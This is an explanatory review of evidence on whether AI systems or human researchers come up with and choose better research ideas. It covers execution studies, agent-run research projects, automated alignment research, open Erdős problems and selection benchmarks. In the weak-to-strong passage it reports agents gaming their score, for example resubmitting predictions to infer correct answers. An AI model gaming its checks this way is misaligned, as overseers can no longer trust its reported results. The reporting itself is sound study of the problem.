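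Part of the AI decline may also be due to chance. Across all the ideas in the 2024 study, the AI proposals led the human ones by about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness, or 0.5 for those Si picked by hand. Among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, the AI lead had been 1.2 points. When ratings are this noisy, a group that starts unusually high will tend to fall on a second rating even if the ideas haven't changed. This could explain up to about two fifths of the difference between the AI and human declines in effectiveness, but not the rest.

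Researchers also spent more time on the human ideas, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI ideas. The extra time may have improved the projects based on human ideas, or those ideas may have given researchers more to do. Reviewers saw no difference in code quality or in how faithfully the projects followed the proposals, so there is little sign that researchers treated the AI ideas carelessly.

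These results come from three-month projects on prompting, with ideas from one 2024 model. They might not hold for ideas that need large datasets, heavy computing or new theory, or for ideas outside AI research. Newer models might also be better at predicting which of their proposals will fail.

### Why the paper ratings misled

Reviewers tend to assume that a proposal will work. One reviewer in the 2024 study wrote that an AI proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. The reviewer added that they might well fail, but gave a score that assumed success. After the experiments were run, reviewers could see what the method achieved. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, turned out to be hardly better than a basic prompt for empathy.

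Feasibility also counted for very little when reviewers scored the written proposals. The overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but less than 0.1 with feasibility. In their comments, reviewers did criticise AI proposals for vague steps, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions, and one proposal required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. They more often described the human proposals as small advances that would probably work.

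In some cases, the AI had proposed an impressive experiment that would have taken too much time and money to carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" called for native speakers of several languages to judge the results, which excited reviewers of the proposal. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and reviewers of the finished project criticised the lack of human judges. Researchers dropped a human evaluation in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas still declined significantly more than the human ideas, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the decline.

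More of the decline seems to come from faults that only became visible in finished work. Reviewers of the projects considered whether the experiments compared the method with good alternatives, whether the measurements were suitable and how much computing the method used, points rarely raised in reviews of the proposals. For most scores, a proposal's rating was only weakly related to the finished project's rating, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem less exciting once carried out. Si and colleagues suggest that models could learn to predict an idea's results, so that choosing among ideas would take fewer resources.

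Judges in newer comparisons can also prefer polished text to tested work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the final texts preferred the untested version in ten of 26 pairs, and giving the judge related literature did not prevent this. The sample is small, and an untested idea is not necessarily worse. But the authors' versions had at least been through an experiment, and in these ten pairs that was not apparent from the text.

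### Proposals that copied existing work

The drop in novelty needs a separate explanation, because a disappointing result does not make a method less original. Perhaps some of the AI ideas were never original, and the first reviewers, who spent about half an hour on each proposal, did not recognise their sources.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents specifically for copying from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi had newly generated most of the documents with Si and colleagues' program. The experts judged that 24% of the documents closely paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, and the original papers' authors confirmed these cases. The share was 36% with unconfirmed claims included. The copied documents included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples.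 Gupta and Pruthi report that the experts found partial overlap with earlier work in a further 32%. The documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the copying, probably because the documents copied methods rather than wording.

These figures do not show how often the proposals in the original study were copied, because most of the 50 documents were new. The experts were also told to presume there was copying to find, which makes them more likely to detect real copying but also to mistake ordinary similarity for it. Determining whether AI copies more than people do would require examining human proposals with equal suspicion. Reviewers in the 2024 study called several of the human ideas minor variations on known techniques, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence against a proposal's novelty.

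Other researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Beel (2025), commenting on a *Nature* article about AI-generated research, says some fear plagiarism while others see only incremental overlap. The distinction matters for credit, but less for judging who has better ideas. A close paraphrase of a published method offers nothing new even if nobody calls it plagiarism, so a novelty score that rewards it is too high.

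### Agents with a whole research project

In 2024, Si and colleagues also tried to have a coding agent carry out the ideas. It wrote working code but often skipped or altered steps of the method, so its results were misleading. Agents have since become far better at this, and researchers can now have them do an entire project, including coming up with the ideas.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. At least one of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

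For one question, the agent had to find out whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits, and whether each can be measured and controlled by changing the model's parameters. For the other, it had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The accuracy of these models can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The alarm had to go off when accuracy really fell but ignore harmless changes in the data, without knowing the correct answers. It also had to use some special feature of these models.

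Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software, but the agents solved all the other technical problems themselves. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

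The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had picked its traits by hand, without any principle. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected to its main conclusion. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen agreed from experience that the tested signals fail, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". He also thought the alarm the agent proposed instead was a version of existing methods.

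Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent went through six approaches in its first fourteen hours, rejected all of them, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days.

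The agents gave up their best ideas too quickly, then held on to the weak papers that resulted. They regularly had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the serious objections were mixed with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Both agents had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished, although their own reviewer was still advising rejection.

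Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of judgement and creative problem-solving, while some of their co-authors see it as faulty reasoning or fixation on an early choice. The results fit more than one of these descriptions, but they suggest that producing plausible first ideas is a different skill from finding another idea after the first has failed, and that the agents were much worse at finding another. The researchers found no significant attempt by the agents to make their results look better than they were. Africa thought one finding, that a model can acquire the style of a misbehaving model without the misbehaviour, went against expectations.

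The choice of model and software does not seem to explain the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own coding software, and this agent also failed to produce anything new. Unlike the earlier agent, which had relied mainly on artificial changes to data, it found a real dataset of the kind the project needed. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly.

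The study covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them impatient with different ones. In a side comment, Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his group's paper, which the agent had never seen. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the study compares the agents with the standard of a top conference rather than with a person under equal conditions. More time might not have helped much, given how the agents used the time they had, but that is a guess. Some of the lead researchers are also publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress, as they point out. The team released the reviews so that readers could check its interpretation, along with logs for the project whose original paper is now public.

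Even if the result holds for other projects, its importance depends on how much of AI research resembles the two questions, which left the agents to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much progress may come instead from improving a fixed score. Agents have already beaten people at that kind of work, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did in April 2026.

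## New ideas where answers can be checked automatically

The agents that failed at open-ended research had to judge for themselves whether an approach was working, and they judged badly. On many other problems, an automatic checker, such as a test, proof checker or score, can determine without human judgement whether an attempt succeeded. With such a checker, agents have outscored experienced researchers and solved open problems in mathematics. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that people are still better than AI at coming up with ideas.

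### Propose, run, score, repeat

Suppose an agent has to speed up code that trains a small AI model and currently takes 100 seconds to run. The agent proposes a change, such as using less precise numbers in part of the calculation, and runs the new version. An automatic checker times the run and checks whether the results are still correct. If they are, and the run took 90 seconds, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If the run was slower or the results were wrong, the agent returns to the previous version, records what happened and tries something else. A bad idea takes up only a few minutes of computing.

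In Anthropic's speed test, which works roughly like this, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, compared with 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview eleven months later. A result like this doesn't require a brilliant idea, because the gains multiply. About 41 successive improvements of 10% would make code 50 times faster. But easy improvements run out, as may have happened in the NanoGPT speedrun.

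Other problems, such as proving a theorem, allow no partial credit, but repeated attempts help there too. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

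A model that is right one time in 50 is nearly useless to somebody who asks once, but it will probably solve the problem within 100 attempts, while a model that is right one time in 5,000 probably won't. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for weak guesses, but only if each guess has a reasonable chance of being right.

The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. If 100 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, contain only 20 distinct ideas, the overall chance of success falls from 87% to 33%, so models' tendency to repeat themselves also hurts them here. When good ideas are rare, the checker has to be very accurate. If one idea in 1,000 is good and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, it will accept about ten bad ideas along with each good one.

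### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's project of April 2026 applied this loop to a problem in AI safety. Future AI systems may be more capable than the people who supervise them, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and one eight times as large as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. The project aimed to find a training method that would make the student as accurate as if it had learned from correct labels.

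The researchers measured a method's success by how much of the gap it recovered between the teacher's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels. If these accuracies were 60% and 80%, a method that brought a student to 64.6% would recover 23% of the gap, and one that brought it to 79.4% would recover 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000.

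The researchers had less time than the agents and a different job. If they worked eight-hour days, they had about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total, and they spent it tuning published methods rather than inventing new ones. The result therefore does not show that Claude produces better ideas per hour than a researcher, but it does show that many hours of Claude's work are affordable. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000.

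Some of the agents' methods succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method compared the teacher's labels with the student's internal representations of the examples. A label was more likely to be useful if the teacher had given the same label to examples that the student represented similarly. The method trained the student on the half of the examples that scored best on this and related measures, and it recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues describe the method as "alien", though they could still understand it.

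Besides the problem and the scoring rule, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different broad direction to start from. When they repeated the experiment without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and their best score was lower. In less formal trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the results were much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, as with the AI proposals in the Stanford study. Agents that developed ideas as they went could drop one after an early bad result.

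The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer, submitted again and saw from the new score which answer was correct. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made the teacher unnecessary. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and fixing the known ones did not stop the agents from finding more.

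A method that exploits quirks of one dataset should fail on another, so the researchers tested two methods on new tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline, according to a passage quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 454*. The other worked on maths but failed on coding. The researchers then tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. That method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but here the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. The researchers suspect they adapted the method poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to depend on the particular data and models used to find them.

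### Agents against 28 researchers

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with a larger group of people. It covered ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. The agent then received a score based on three to five public tests.

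For each test, the scoring measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, so agents could not win by concentrating on the easy tests. A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

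Anthropic's summary of the study highlights the result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. These figures compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, because the people could not test an idea, see the score and revise it. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 scores, each with some random error. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard error of 3 percentage points, luck alone would put the highest about 8 points above the true value. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the agents' top methods also improved the models on tests the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the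 study mostly measures the value of feedback. To find out whose ideas are better, researchers would have to give people the same tests, the same number of attempts and an assistant to write the code.

Most of the agents' ideas were not very new. On the problem of mistaken beliefs, 98% of their methods relied on one published technique, training a model on its own answers in cases where it had not given in. Chen and colleagues got more unusual methods by having a language model reject familiar proposals. On the two problems where they tried this, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so people had no lead in novelty either, at least as scored by a language model. In a separate behavioural test, one of the two unusual methods did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse.

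In another comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, which seems to conflict with the April finding that assigned directions help. The August agents all began with a shared survey of earlier research, which may have given them enough to start from. In a single trial without the survey, the best method closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Because the survey consisted largely of other people's ideas, Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help.

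The August study also had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and it closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released version of Opus 4.8, had closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate how well its version of Opus 4.8 would behave elsewhere.

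Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", describes the findings better because the agents improved behaviour that already had good tests. Somebody has to recognise a new kind of failure before anyone can write a test for it.

### Sixty-eight open problems

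Mathematics suits the loop unusually well because a computer can check a proof completely. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a careful test of whether AI models can solve open mathematical problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some of them easy and obscure. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Five AI models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.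 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying software. Counting every attempt, the model solved one problem six times out of six and another four times out of four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts on the remaining problems, which suggests that its average chance of success on them was below about 2% per attempt. Repeated attempts raised the number of solved problems from two to five, but they also raised the cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000, most of which was spent on failed attempts.

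The model may have better mathematical ideas than these figures suggest, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another well-known conjecture of Erdős in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an earlier theorem that the paper could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, a quarter of the list in about two months. Bloom had chosen only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

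### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts prove

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems or groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives percentages from which the number of results in each category can be calculated.

| | Number (approximate) | Share of problems posed |
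|---|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI calls fully solved | 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

The roughly 156 results with a complete Lean proof are the best supported. But Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems. Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

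The other results, more than half of the total, depend on written arguments that people must check. OpenAI accepts that some of these may contain errors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). A day after releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew one because of a sign error, along with two that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Corrections are normal in research mathematics, and 17 manuscripts out of 722 is not many, but that figure covers only errors found so far. A company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

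The most famous claims need the most caution. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann Hypothesis. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Epoch AI's list, some of the best later evidence, shows many of the Erdős problems in the release as solved, but it covers only a small part of the collection.

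Even if only the results with a Lean proof hold up, the model has solved or advanced more open problems than any mathematician could attempt in a year. It did this partly by making cheap attempts at many problems. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate costs $100 to $1,000. The model made about 17 attempts for each full solution, so each solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 if failures cost as much as successes. A mathematician who solved one in every 17 open problems they tried would have an extraordinary career, and would spend far longer than three hours on each.

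### Whose idea a result was

A proof checker can establish that an answer is right, but not that it is new. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science work at the time, credited GPT-5 with solving ten open Erdős problems. It had found solutions that other people had already published. The ideas were not the model's, but finding them was useful because Bloom's catalogue still listed the problems as open.

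A more bitter dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had produced a solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it took another 17. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Both sides' claims are reported second-hand in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which does not settle who is right.

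An AI company could also benefit from other people's judgement without seeing any of their work. The mathematician Terence Tao says that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company learns from the rumour that an expert thinks the problem is ready to be solved, which is valuable when there are thousands of problems to choose from. A model might then find every step of the proof without help, but a person would still have identified the problem. Tao worries that researchers will stop sharing promising directions.

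Complete records would make credit easier to assign. In the April study, Wen and colleagues knew which directions they had assigned, and their logs contained the methods the agents proposed. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, according to Leech and colleagues. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt included a hint about how to answer the question.

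## Choosing which problems and ideas to pursue

An automatic checker can verify that an agent has solved a problem, but not whether the problem was worth solving. Someone usually has to decide that before there are any results, and the decision comes up more often now that AI makes ideas easy to generate. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with capable models, come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

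### Why selection is hard to measure

Testing whether people or models choose better ideas is hard, because someone would have to give both the same list, carry out every idea on it and compare how their choices did. The Stanford group that had researchers carry out 43 ideas needed about 100 hours of work per idea, and the importance of a result may only become clear years later. Ordinary records don't help much, because a laboratory that rejects an idea normally never learns what it would have achieved. If a manager picks five projects from fifty candidates and all five succeed, the manager may have excellent judgement, or any of the fifty might have succeeded.

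Asking experts takes fewer resources, but they disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research. When they worked alone, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues later recorded the researchers discussing their scores and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

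Studies of selection therefore use a proxy for an idea's true value, such as expert preferences, experimental scores, citations, or the papers a field later publishes. People look much better on some of these proxies than on others.

### Agreement with experienced researchers

TASTE uses expert preferences about research proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to participants in a four-month Anthropic research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and worked out questions that might have led to them. One question was what research would help when defences score well in tests but new attacks still get through. The team dropped the poor questions, added some of its own and ended up with 45. Claude then generated 80 new proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each, or 135, so the experts judged only proposals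 written by AI.

Ten researchers took part, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four people scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs never spoke to each other, so each pair's scores could be checked against the other's. Discussion alone did not raise agreement between the pairs, which went from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

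For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues paired two proposals only if the same researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals. The two proposals address different questions in 74 pairs and the same question in 18.

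The other researchers agreed with the recorded preference in an estimated 77% of pairs. Often none of them had scored both proposals, so the team drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two, leaving out ties. The estimate also depends on which pairs remain after the limit of ten appearances is applied, and other ways of applying the limit gave figures between 70% and 82%.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, the highest of the 19 models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest general models at the time, scored 51% and 48%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The 19 models averaged 52%, and if all of them had guessed independently at random, the best would probably still have scored about 60%. Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence of skill, though its score rose from 48% to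 60% with more reasoning effort. The evidence that models did worse than people is stronger, because even Fable 5 was ten points below the lowest estimate of human agreement.

Part of that gap may have little to do with judging research. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the question from them. Other details of the wording also affected accuracy. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict which proposal the researchers preferred, and 62% when asked for its own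 opinion.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with these particular researchers, one of whom supplied about 40% of the preferences that count as correct. A model that avoided a mistake common among AI safety researchers would lose points for it. The researchers may agree with each other because they recognise good work, or because they have read the same papers and follow the same fashions. Nobody has checked their preferences against the outcomes of the 135 proposals.

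### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead of preferences. They collected pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The correct answer was the method that won on more of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The model then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

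Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts, five for each of five topics, on 45 of the harder pairs. The majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A difference of seven pairs could be luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would probably spend choosing a project for the next year. But they had published an average of 19 papers each, and counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised the human score to just 60%.

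The experts did not agree much either. Each expert's answer matched the group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But if five people answered by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own answer counts towards it.

Pairs of ideas taken from published papers are biased, because one idea is often the authors' own and authors have little reason to publish a method that loses. A model might learn to identify the authors' idea from its description rather than its merits. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts, including a preference for newer or longer ideas, and found little effect on accuracy. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford execution study, and it was right 63.6% of the time. This figure is a better guide to the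 system's usefulness than the 77%, although the sample is small.

People beat AI in TASTE and lost to it in Wen and colleagues' study, but the 77% in TASTE is how often researchers agreed with one another, whereas the 48.9% is how often they were right about an experiment's result. Researchers can share a preference and all be wrong about the result. TASTE also kept only pairs that somebody felt sure about, while Wen and colleagues deliberately used difficult ones. The AI systems weren't comparable either, because the one that beat the experts had been trained on thousands of past results. Models without that training scored close to 50% in both studies.

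The two tests would measure different skills even if they used the same pairs and the same models. A preference between research proposals includes an opinion about whether the problem matters. Wen and colleagues' system only had to predict which method would score higher, and a method can score higher on every measure even if the problem isn't worth working on.

Newer models can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as detecting toxic comments or identifying dog breeds. They ran the changes and asked five current models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation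 in results. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that running only the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first would achieve, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea.

That would save a company a lot of computing, but the 82% probably overstates the model's ability. Half of the prompts asked for a change that would make the score worse, to get a balanced set of results. A research team's candidates are all supposed to help, and the differences between them are likely to be harder to see. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. No people made the same predictions, so the study can't show whether people or the model would predict better.

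### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher also has to decide what to try after each result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding, on eight problems in AI development such as selecting training data. A person or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for every participant. Each participant could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

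Jaffe and Sherburn scored participants by how much computing they needed. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches with 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

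This is direct evidence against the claim that people still have better research taste than AI, at least for one part of it. The people were experts in the relevant field and had the same tools and budget as the models, but they did worse on measured results. They were also no more original. A language model compared the submissions with published work and found no invented component in the human submissions or in any of the 540 AI submissions it examined. Most of the better submissions combined known methods.

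People were still better at deciding which results to trust. The strongest experts measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored smaller improvements. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check their results. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea partway.

The problems also came with a fast and reliable score, which research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems and described the goal only loosely, though the problems were still chosen for the model. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with four problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this version and might also have done worse.

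### When a researcher takes a detour

Anthropic's next-step test uses decisions from real work, where there was no score to aim for. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unproductive direction before recovering. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

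Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher chose badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being better. The figures therefore don't mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

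We can't tell who would do better over a whole project without knowing how often researchers go astray, which Anthropic does not report. Purely as an illustration, if researchers go astray in a share s of all moments, the AI suggestion is better in 64% × s + 20% × (1 − s) of cases. This exceeds 50% only if s is greater than 30/44, or about 68%.

| Moments at which the researcher goes astray | Calculation | AI suggestion is better |
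|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 64% + 0.50 × 20% | 42% |
| 68% | 0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 64% + 0.10 × 20% | 60% |

A competent researcher presumably gets fewer than two thirds of decisions wrong, so replacing the researcher with the model would probably make most projects worse. But this calculation is a big simplification, because real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad. The 20% is also an approximate figure for several models, while the 64% is for the best one. And the other 80% of cases need not all be bad advice, since they may include cases where the researcher had already found a good next step and the model suggested the same one.

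A researcher could also ask for the model's suggestion at every step and follow it only when it seems better. If researchers could always tell when it was better, they would gain from the 64% and lose nothing from the rest. But they would have to recognise a detour while still on it, which the researchers in the 129 cases did not do right away.

### Choosing a direction for research

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of problems by comparing AI proposals with the work researchers went on to do. The team gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and automated research, and collected more than 90,000 proposals. A language model then compared papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026 with similar proposals on five points, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Agreement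 on a rarer point counted for more.

Human papers don't match one another very closely on this measure either, so Zhong and colleagues used the match among the 2026 papers as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that level. Giving the agents an overview of the field or generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

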